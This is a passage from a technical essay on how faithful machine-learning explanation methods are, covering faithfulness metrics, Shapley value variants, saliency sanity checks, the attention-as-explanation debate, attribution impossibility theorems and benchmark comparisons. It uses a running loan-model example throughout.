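SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

A good rationale has low sufficiency, meaning that the features in R are enough to keep the score high, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the score falls without them. In the loan model, with removed features set to 0, the rationale {income, debt} has the best possible values, a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1. The rationale {income} also has a comprehensiveness of 1, because the model rejects the applicant if her income is low. But its sufficiency is 1, the worst possible, because high income alone doesn't get her approved.

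With a slightly more complex model, the formulas can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the bank's new model gives 0.6 to anyone who has a high income, a guarantor or both, and adds 0.4 for low debt. An applicant with all three features scores 1. The table compares three explanations of her score. In each, the rationale is the feature with the largest attribution. For infidelity, each change removes one of the three features, chosen with equal probability.

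| Attributions to income, guarantor and debt | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | income | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0.4 | debt | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0, 1.4 | debt | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

High income alone gives a score of 0.6 and low debt alone gives 0.4, so "income" does better than "debt" on sufficiency. But "debt" does better on comprehensiveness, because removing low debt lowers the applicant's score by 0.4, while removing high income leaves it unchanged, since she still has a guarantor. The attributions 0, 0, 0.4 exactly match the effect of removing each feature on its own, so their infidelity is 0, although their sufficiency is worse than that of the explanation that names income. The attributions 0, 0, 1.4 greatly overstate the effect of debt, which raises their infidelity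 but doesn't change their comprehensiveness, because comprehensiveness depends only on which feature ranks first.

Shanklin and colleagues used a model with four features and a score of 20 to prove that any two of these criteria can disagree in this way. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. An explanation with exactly these attributions has an infidelity of 0, but it is the worst of the three explanations they compare on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness when the rationale consists of the two features with the largest attributions. The model is not especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

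### The choices inside a metric

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the criteria disagree because each involves three choices. An evaluator chooses which inputs to compare with x, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. They write this as

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν,

where e is the explanation, ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ assesses a single comparison and 𝒜 combines the results. For infidelity, ν is the distribution of changes I, ℓ is minus the squared error of the prediction, and 𝒜 is the mean. The minus sign makes larger values mean greater faithfulness.

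They rewrote eight existing criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

| Criterion | What the evaluator changes | A good result | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | the input, by random amounts | predicted and actual changes in score match | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features of a fixed size | sets with larger total attributions lower the score more | correlation |
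| Comprehensiveness | removes the rationale | the score falls | one comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | disturbs features cumulatively, most important first | the score falls early | mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | adds noise to the top features | the score moves in either direction | mean |
| Sufficiency | keeps only the rationale | the score stays high | one comparison |
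| Insertion | restores features to a blurred image, most important first | the score rises early | mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | adds noise to all but the top features | the score barely moves | mean |

Even with the same model and infidelity formula, changing which features the evaluator removes can reverse the ranking of two explanations. For the original loan model's approval of (1,1,1), occlusion gives the scores 1, 1, 0 and integrated gradients gives 1/2, 1/2, 0. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, occlusion predicts every result and has an infidelity of 0, while integrated gradients has an infidelity of 1/6. If the evaluator removes all three features at once, the model's score falls by 1. Integrated gradients predicts this fall exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while occlusion predicts a fall of 2 and has an infidelity of 1.

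Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why criteria for faithfulness disagree. Researchers might have different ideas of faithfulness, share one idea that leaves details open, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second. For example, "income matters" could mean that the approval depends on income or that income is enough for approval, and requiring the explanation to be accurate does not determine which meaning to test. If they are right, better measurement will not remove the disagreement, and evaluators must justify their choices by how people will use the explanation, as the paper does for the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants.

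This argument is convincing for the eight criteria, but its scope is narrow. The framework covers only criteria that use the model's scores on different inputs, which excludes tests that retrain the model or change its activations. The criteria in the table therefore share a behavioural standard of accuracy partly because the framework leaves out other kinds. Shanklin and colleagues mention one rival idea of faithfulness, in which the model's internal computation must run through the explanation. Better comparison inputs can't settle that kind of disagreement.

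### True to the model or true to the data

The choice of comparison inputs matters as much when computing an explanation as when testing one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines this choice for Shapley values. Marginal values, which the paper calls interventional, draw unknown features from all cases, while conditional values, which it calls observational, draw them only from cases that share the known features.

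Suppose that everyone with a high income lives in the postcode c and nobody else does, so that c always equals a. Income and debt are independent, and each is 1 half the time. For the applicant (1,1,1) and the loan model f = ab, the two value functions are:

| Features known | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| income | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| debt | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| postcode | 1/4 | 1/2 |
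| income and debt | 1 | 1 |
| income and postcode | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| debt and postcode | 1/2 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of income, debt, postcode** | **3/8, 3/8, 0** | **1/6, 5/12, 1/6** |

The columns differ in the rows where the postcode is known and income is not. The postcode reveals the applicant's income, so knowing the postcode raises the conditional expectation from 1/4 to 1/2, just as knowing her income would. Income and postcode receive equal credit, although the model ignores the postcode. The value of debt rises from 3/8 to 5/12. Without the postcode in the explanation, the conditional values of income and debt would both be 3/8, so adding an unused feature changes the credit of the features that the model uses.

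Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was 0, but its conditional value was nonzero because it is correlated with the features the model used. Including it also reduced the relative importance of those features.

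Critics of conditional values object that these values can give credit to a feature that never changes the output. Critics of interventional values object that these depend on the model's outputs for impossible inputs, such as a high-income applicant from outside the postcode. Chen and colleagues argue that each kind is right for some purposes, since interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data".

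Their example of the first purpose is a loan model. They trained a logistic regression to predict default from records of a lending website, then ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. Replacing the features with their averages in this order, up to ten of them, lowered the predicted risk much more with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. But the arithmetic almost guarantees this result. For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is

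φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average. This is exactly how much the prediction changes when xᵢ is replaced by μᵢ, so the test rewards the quantity that interventional values already compute. It confirms that they describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs one by one. It doesn't show that a real applicant could change one feature while the others stay the same.

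In the second example, the goal was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso regression, which tends to pick only a few features from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the regression had not used. This is useful for choosing genes to test in a laboratory, but it is a finding about the genes, not the regression.

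The disagreement is also about whether a model's outputs for cases that never occur count as part of its behaviour. Suppose a second bank uses g = cb, which checks the postcode instead of income. As long as c always equals a, the two banks make the same decision about every real applicant and have the same conditional values, 1/6, 5/12 and 1/6. The second bank's interventional values are 0, 3/8 and 3/8. An auditor who wants to know which bank uses the postcode needs the interventional values, which differ between the banks because they are computed partly from outputs for applicants who don't exist.

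*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, based on what would happen if someone set the known features to their values. The result depends on what causes the correlation. If high incomes lead people to move to the postcode, setting the postcode has no effect on income, and the values are 3/8, 3/8, 0. If living in the postcode raises incomes, setting the postcode also raises income, and the values are 1/6, 5/12, 1/6. But few analysts know what causes all the correlations in their data.

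Conditional values are also harder to compute because they require estimates of how the features depend on one another, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. But if faithfulness means accuracy about a particular model, it is hard to defend crediting a feature that cannot affect that model's output. Chen and colleagues likewise think that being true to the model is best for most applications of explanation methods.

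### Two trees with the same outputs

Interventional and conditional values both satisfy implementation invariance, since neither depends on how a model computes its outputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed it as an axiom in 2017. It also follows from the model assumption, which holds that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) used this idea to test attention weights by training models that imitated another model's predictions but produced different explanations.

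Default (path-dependent) TreeSHAP violates the axiom. It gives income 0.45 and debt 0.15 in the loan tree that splits on income first, but the reverse in the equivalent tree that splits on debt first. The interventional and conditional values are 0.30 for each feature in both trees. In their 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues wrote that TreeSHAP divides credit equally among all features that a rule joins by "and". The loan rule has this form, so the unequal values show that the claim doesn't hold for the default version when features are correlated. They also differ from the conditional values, which the default version was meant to estimate.

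In practice, a bank could end up with either tree. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows this with two features that range from −1 to 1. The output is 2.03 if the second feature is negative. Otherwise it is 1 if the first feature is negative and 2 if it is positive. A tree can split on either feature first, and the two splits score almost equally on standard measures of quality, so small chance differences in training could determine which comes first. For the 27% of cases where the output is 1, default TreeSHAP assigns about −0.49 to the first feature and −0.25 to the second in one tree, but −0.29 and −0.45 in the other. The interventional values are about −0.40 and −0.35 in both trees.

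Passing this test is not enough to make an explanation faithful. A method that gave every feature of every model a score of 0 would pass. Conditional values also pass, although they give the unused postcode as much credit as income. Query-only methods pass automatically, apart from sampling noise, so only methods that use the model's internals can fail. Including implementation invariance in the definition of faithfulness therefore favours query-only methods before any experiment.

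### Should a different mechanism get a different explanation?

If faithfulness means accuracy about the internal computation, the axiom is wrong, because two models can reach the same outputs by different steps. The difference matters to anyone who plans to alter a model. In the loan network described earlier, one unit adds 99 for the postcode and another subtracts it, so an explanation of the network's behaviour correctly gives the postcode no role. But if an engineer who wanted a smaller network deleted the unit that subtracts 99, the network would approve everyone from that postcode. She could have foreseen this from a good account of the mechanism, which would have to differ from the account of a network without those two units.

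This does not justify default TreeSHAP. The order of the splits is a fact about a tree, but nobody could recover it from the numbers 0.45 and 0.15, which also depend on how many training applicants went down each branch. A method that explains equivalent models differently may be describing their mechanisms or just responding to details irrelevant to the reader's question.

Explaining a network's mechanism is also difficult because several explanations can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". An explanation of the mechanism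 must specify which algorithm the network uses and which units carry out each step.

Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. In the first, the researcher looks for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when everything else is deleted, and then interprets its units. They found 85 circuits whose outputs were all correct. Each circuit had on average about 536 valid interpretations in terms of logical steps such as "and" and "or", making more than 45,000 explanations in all.

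The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that behave like its intermediate steps. To check a match, the researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the network's activations, and sees whether the two still give the same output. With only two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of matching steps to units that passed every such check, and both algorithms had matches in the same network.

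As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the circuit strategy, and from 8 to about 3,700 with the other. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit under the circuit strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one matching under the other. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, with no clear further reduction beyond four functions.

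The count of circuits probably overstates the problem. A circuit that works alone shows only that its units are enough to produce the behaviour, just as a rationale with good sufficiency shows that its features are enough. If two parts of a network do the same job, each will pass this test, even if the network relies mainly on one of them. Méloux and colleagues mention stricter criteria, similar to comprehensiveness, that also check whether the excluded parts have any effect. The second strategy's results are harder to dismiss in this way, because it changes activations inside the complete network and still leaves many incompatible explanations.

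In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in a stricter version of the matching test, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. A more pragmatic response is to stop asking for a unique explanation and allow several, if each correctly predicts what the network will do and what happens when someone changes it.

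All of this evidence comes from tiny networks. In a larger one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked. They accept that language models may differ, since they learn far more complex tasks and have a different architecture. But they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should have to show why.

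## Does access to internals make an explanation more faithful?

There is a good argument that access to a model's internals makes explanations more faithful. The internal computation produces the output, and a method with access can examine that computation directly instead of inferring it from a sample of inputs. Supporters of query-only methods can answer that behaviour is what matters, and that an investigator can make enough queries to test it directly. Access also does not guarantee knowing how a model works, because even a network with two layers of three units can have thousands of valid explanations.

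Both arguments work for the loan model. The neuron's zero weight and the four pairs of queries each show that the postcode never affects a decision. For larger models, each argument has a step that often fails.

### Exact answers from trees

Whether a method can read a model's internal computation depends on the model, and trees are the best case. Lundberg and colleagues used random data to build models of 1,000 trees each, and ran several explanation methods on them ten times each. KernelSHAP and another sampling method gave somewhat different values on each run, while TreeSHAP always gave the same ones. On data from kidney patients, the sampling methods came closer to the exact values as they made more queries. On models with only three features, the sampling methods were as accurate as TreeSHAP.

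For trees, access to a model's internals removes sampling error, but no comparable algorithm exists for large neural networks in general. Methods that use a network's internals multiply, clip and add up its parameters and activations according to rules their designers chose, and the result may depend very little on what the network has learned.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much several methods depend on a network's weights. They computed a saliency map for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers and computed the map again. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains it should change a great deal. They randomised Inception v3, an image-recognition network, in 17 steps from the output back to the input, and also tested smaller networks that recognised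 handwritten digits or items of clothing.

When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's layers, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however many layers were scrambled. Guided backpropagation passes gradients back through the network like ordinary backpropagation but sets negative ones to zero at every ReLU. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, also stayed almost the same.

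With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores changed almost immediately. The pixels stayed in much the same order when ranked by absolute score, but the correlation between the signed scores and the original map fell to about zero.

The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, and any gradient times 0 is 0, so the shape of the digit appears in the map whatever the weights are. Occlusion doesn't use internals, but it has the same weakness when it replaces pixels with black. Pixels that are already black get a score of 0, so the map will still tend to show the digit.

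In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training examples and does no better than guessing on new ones. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so someone who saw only the map might well have accepted it as a good explanation.

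The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why for a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so all the gradients are equal. At an edge, different ReLUs are on and the gradient changes, so edges are visible in the map even if the weights are random.

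*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a partial defence of guided backpropagation. It argues that features of the task can confound the test, and uses images that contain more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. It therefore passed this version of the test, as plain gradients did. The two results are compatible because a map can show the only object in an image without depending much on the network, whereas a map of an image with two objects can reveal which one the network uses.

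The 2021 paper accepts the test's underlying principle that a map that doesn't depend on the model can't explain it. But passing the test proves little, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would also pass. Its maps would change completely after every change to the weights, and none of them would explain anything. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between maps for a new image classifier before and after randomisation, but went too far in concluding from this that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

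### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often fail to show which words matter to a network's output, even though the network itself uses those weights. They studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions, produce a vector for each word and then average the vectors using attention weights.

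They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if two rankings put all words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across datasets and classes, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leaving words out. Gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

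In simpler networks that process each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. τ is probably lower in recurrent networks because they mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, so a large weight on the vector for "waste" is partly a weight on the words around it.

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights. In one negative film review, the network gave the word "waste" a large weight. They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that left the output unchanged at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

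Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace replaced the computed weights with ones the network might never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one. For example, if two words contribute equally to a "negative" prediction, moving weight from one to the other leaves the output unchanged, but the original weights still describe the average that the network computed.

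They then checked whether the networks needed attention by forcing all attention weights to be equal. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on a set of newsgroup posts. They dropped both datasets, since a network that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

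For the other datasets, they gave the recurrent network's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. They also trained an "adversary", a complete network that imitates the original's predictions but has different attention weights, and gave those weights to the simpler network too. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
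|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than those the simple network learned, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three datasets and equally good on the fourth. But this test shows only that the weights identify words useful for the task, whereas a faithful explanation must identify the words that determined the original network's output.

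Another 2019 experiment, by Serrano and Smith, points to a middle position. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they found that words with the highest attention weights usually affect the output more than those with the lowest, but that many words must often be removed to change a decision. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most of this debate concerned recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Transformers have many, so the results may not apply to them. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

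Researchers still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, and defends its attention weights as a partial explanation of the predictions. To check the weights, the researchers removed the sentences with the highest weights and observed whether the predictions changed. Anyone who knew which sentences to remove could run this test with query-only access. It therefore seems sensible to use internals to form a hypothesis and changes to the input to test it.

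### How many queries are enough?

The case for explaining a model by querying it is based on the claim that the model's behaviour is what matters. An applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected her, or an auditor looking for discrimination, can reasonably accept this claim, but an engineer who plans to delete part of a network can't.

Queries test behaviour directly, but only on the inputs the investigator tries. Suppose a loan model with 30 yes-or-no features also approves anyone who has particular values for 20 of them. If each feature is independently "yes" half the time, about one random applicant in a million has that combination. An investigator who queries 10,000 random applicants has roughly a 1% chance of finding one. If the model is a decision tree, anyone who can read it will find a branch for this rule.

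The problem is smaller for narrow questions about smooth models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered whether a model ignores small changes in one feature. Suppose that if it doesn't ignore them, a change of at most δ can move the output by at least ε. Suppose also that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature. If the output moves by ε at one point, it must then move at least slightly throughout a stretch around that point, about 2ε/L wide. An investigator who tries n random values within the range δ will hit this stretch with a probability of

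1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting the effect. They never produce a false alarm, because the output of a model that ignores the feature doesn't change.

The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require about 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%. At the same rate of growth, 20 features would require about 200 million. The guarantee also depends on L, the limit on how fast the model's output can change. A tree has no such limit because its output jumps, and neither does a model with a hidden rule that applies to one exact combination of features.

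### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that a surrogate can give almost the same outputs as a model while using different features, and so misdescribe how the model computes its outputs. She added that a perfectly faithful surrogate would be equivalent to the original model, so people might as well use an interpretable model from the start.

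This can happen at the bank whose applicants have a high income exactly when they live in postcode c. An investigator who fits a surrogate to real applications might get one that checks postcode instead of income, and would have no reason to reject it.

An investigator could answer Rudin's objection by querying the model on an applicant with high income and low debt from a different postcode. The bank's model approves her and the surrogate doesn't, which exposes the mistake. But no such person exists, so this test is open to the objection to impossible inputs.

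Access to internals helps most here because the neuron's zero weight on the postcode shows that the postcode does not affect its output, so an analyst does not need to test an invented applicant. In a large network, an analyst would first have to find where the network represents the postcode and income, then test which of them it uses.

Rudin's objection that a surrogate can be right for the wrong reasons does not apply to every method that queries the model. Occlusion and permutation importance, for example, fit no surrogate, while some methods that use internals do, such as circuit tracing with its replacement models. Her claim that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model is true of an explanation of everything the model does, but someone who only wants to know whether the postcode matters needs a much smaller explanation, which can be completely accurate.

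Neither argument offers much protection against a dishonest developer, since whoever controls a model can make explanations of either kind misleading.

### A theorem that affects both families

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that some popular methods can be useless for certain questions about behaviour, even when computed exactly. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline or average output. It is linear, in their sense, if it explains each effect on its own when a model adds up separate effects.

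Suppose, for example, that a bank scores applicants by income alone and compares an applicant who earns $50,000 with a reference applicant who earns $20,000. Because income is the only feature, a complete method must attribute the whole difference between the two scores to it. The table shows three possible models, each linear between the listed incomes.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
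| Score at $20,000 (reference) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Score at $40,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Score at $50,000 (applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score at $60,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **SHAP or integrated gradients score for income** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **−0.3** |
| **Effect of earning slightly more** | **raises the score** | **lowers the score** | **raises the score** |

Income has the same attribution in models A and B, but a raise would help the applicant in A and hurt her in B. Models A and C treat everyone who earns between $40,000 and $60,000 the same way, yet income's attribution has opposite signs in the two models. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether the applicant should try to earn more.

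The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model that has both. It follows that no rule for reading these attributions can distinguish two kinds of local behaviour reliably. In terms of sensitivity (how often the rule detects a behaviour that is present) and specificity (how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent),

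specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

if both are measured on the models for which the rule does worst. Someone who ignored the model and answered "yes" 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which is exactly this limit.

The proof requires features that can vary continuously, background data that includes cases outside the range in question, and a class of models flexible enough to bend as models B and C do, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size. The theorem does not cover the original loan model because that model's features have only two values, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof would work for features with more than a few values.

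The results matter because people do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on patients' survival rates. That inference isn't valid in general. If model B's reference applicant earned $50,000 more than the applicant but also scored 0.6, income would get an attribution of 0, even though a small change in income would change the applicant's score.

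Several tasks escape the theorem:

- **Very small changes.** The gradient correctly shows whether a tiny change in a feature affects the output. For models A, B and C, it gives the right direction every time.
- **Linear models.** Each feature has the same effect everywhere, so behaviour far from the applicant reveals behaviour nearby.
- **Questions that repeated queries can answer.** An investigator who wants to know what happens at $55,000 can ask the model, at the cost described above.

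A complete method is also still accurate about the quantity it divides. In model B, the attribution of 0.3 is correct because the applicant scores 0.3 more than the reference applicant. It misleads only people who take it as advice about what to change.

Trained networks could be better behaved than the ones in the proof of a worst-case theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran an experiment on three image datasets and five tabular ones, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. To measure the features' actual effects, they moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attributions could be used to predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

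SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, no method did much better than guessing, perhaps because the image networks were less like linear models.

Access to internals did not determine which methods succeeded here. SHAP, which used queries on the tabular data, and integrated gradients, which used internals, both failed. LIME (queries) and gradients (internals) both succeeded on some tasks. The successful methods all measured the model's behaviour close to the example, while the others also depended on its behaviour at a distant baseline. Both tasks tested small changes, which favoured local methods. A test of how an applicant differs from a reference might have favoured SHAP.

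### Benchmarks on tables and images

Two larger rankings come from researchers presenting their own methods. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues compared eight methods, including TreeExplainer, their software for TreeSHAP, on three types of model. They used 21 metrics for a kidney dataset and 13 for two simulated datasets. TreeExplainer ranked first overall on all three datasets.

Three of the 21 metrics were running time, whether the scores add up to the output, and whether theory guarantees consistency. An exact Shapley method gets full marks on the last two by design. For the other 18, the researchers ranked the features by their scores, hid some of them and recorded the effect on the model. These 18 metrics cover every combination of keeping or removing the top features, ranking features by positive, negative or absolute score, and replacing hidden values with the average, values from a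 random training case, or estimates based on correlations.

These choices affect which methods do well. For example, a metric that fills in hidden values with values from other cases tests something close to what marginal Shapley values compute. Estimating hidden values from correlations helps to avoid unrealistic inputs, but Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that it rewards methods for giving credit to correlated features. The ranking is good evidence that TreeExplainer does well on this kind of test, but weaker evidence that access to a tree's internals makes explanations more faithful more generally.

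In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared explanation methods on 12 tasks that combined six datasets with six types of model. For each task, they ranked the methods on ten metrics and averaged the ranks. Their own method, a network trained to produce explanations, had the best average rank on every task, although it tied for first on two. This is unsurprising, because they trained it to optimise the quantity that, by their own analysis, underlies all ten metrics.

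The existing methods provide a better comparison. Guo and colleagues call many gradient methods "model agnostic", so the table regroups their results by access to model internals. It shows each group's best average rank among 15 methods for images and 9 for text and tabular data. Lower ranks are better.

| Data and model | Best query-only method | Best method using internals |
|---|---|---|
| Retina scans, DeiT | KernelSHAP, 4.2 | Grad-CAM++, 5.0 |
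| Retina scans, EfficientNet | occlusion, 6.5 | LRP, 4.5 |
| Retina scans, ResNet | occlusion, 8.4 | integrated gradients, 4.8 |
| Photographs, DeiT | KernelSHAP, 7.0 | Grad-CAM++, 4.9 |
| Photographs, EfficientNet | KernelSHAP, 5.9 | LRP, 5.0 |
| Photographs, ResNet | LIME, 8.5 | LRP, 4.5 |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | occlusion, 4.6 | integrated gradients, 3.3 |
| Film reviews, transformer | occlusion, 3.6 | Gradient SHAP, 4.0 |
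| News, recurrent network | occlusion, 2.9 | Gradient SHAP, 2.9 |
| News, transformer | occlusion, 2.7 | Gradient SHAP, 4.2 |
| Health survey, small network | occlusion, 3.3 | integrated gradients and plain gradients, 2.8 |
| Wholesale customers, small network | LIME, 2.7 | DeepLIFT, 2.3 |

Methods that use internals did best on eight tasks and query-only methods on three, with one tie. But the image comparison included 11 existing methods that use internals and only three that don't. If access made no difference, the best method would be expected to come from the larger group on about 4.7 of the six image tasks, and it did on five. On text and tables, with four methods on each side, those using internals did best on three tasks and query-only methods on two.

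The settings also put some query-only methods at a disadvantage. LIME and KernelSHAP got only ten samples per explanation, while Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 coalitions for KernelSHAP on data with about ten features. Ten samples cannot determine a separate weight for every word in a film review, so the low ranks of these two methods partly reflect sampling noise.

All ten metrics change parts of the input and measure the effect on the output, which favours methods that do the same. Occlusion, which needs few queries, measures almost exactly what some of these metrics test, so its good results on text are hard to interpret. Shanklin and colleagues showed that the choice of comparison inputs can determine which explanation counts as more faithful.

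Differences within each group were often larger than those between the groups. LRP was the best or second-best existing method on all four tasks with convolutional networks (EfficientNet and ResNet), but its average ranks were 12.0 and 10.2 on the two tasks with DeiT, an image transformer. Its rules evidently suited the convolutional networks much better, even though it had access to the internals of both kinds of network.

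Guided backpropagation ranked ahead of plain gradients on five of the six image tasks, even though its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights. On retina scans with EfficientNet, it tied with occlusion for second place among existing methods. Because networks often rely on the visible structures in an image, a map that marks those structures can score well when an evaluator deletes the marked parts, even if the map contains little information about the network.

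## Direct comparisons on language models

A more direct test of whether access to a model's internals helps is to give two investigators the same model, let only one look inside it, and compare how much they find. Researchers have run several such tests on language models since 2025. In most of these tests, the researchers first trained a particular behaviour into the model, so they knew the right answer and could count how often each investigator found it.

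### The elicitation confound

Access to a model's internals can appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model that outputs its rule when asked the right question. One investigator reads the activations, notices something about debt, asks about debt and gets the whole rule. Another, who can only query the model, never thinks to ask about debt. The first investigator does better, but gets the rule from a question that either could have asked.

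Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. If prompting alone can reveal a behaviour, a gain from internals may only reflect better prompting. They prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Here D is the list of queries and answers, V is any explanation the model gave in words, and W is the output of a tool that uses the model's internals. X is a new input, Y is the model's yes-or-no answer to it, and Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor of Y. The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y once D, V and X are known. If it is zero, W cannot improve the best predictions.

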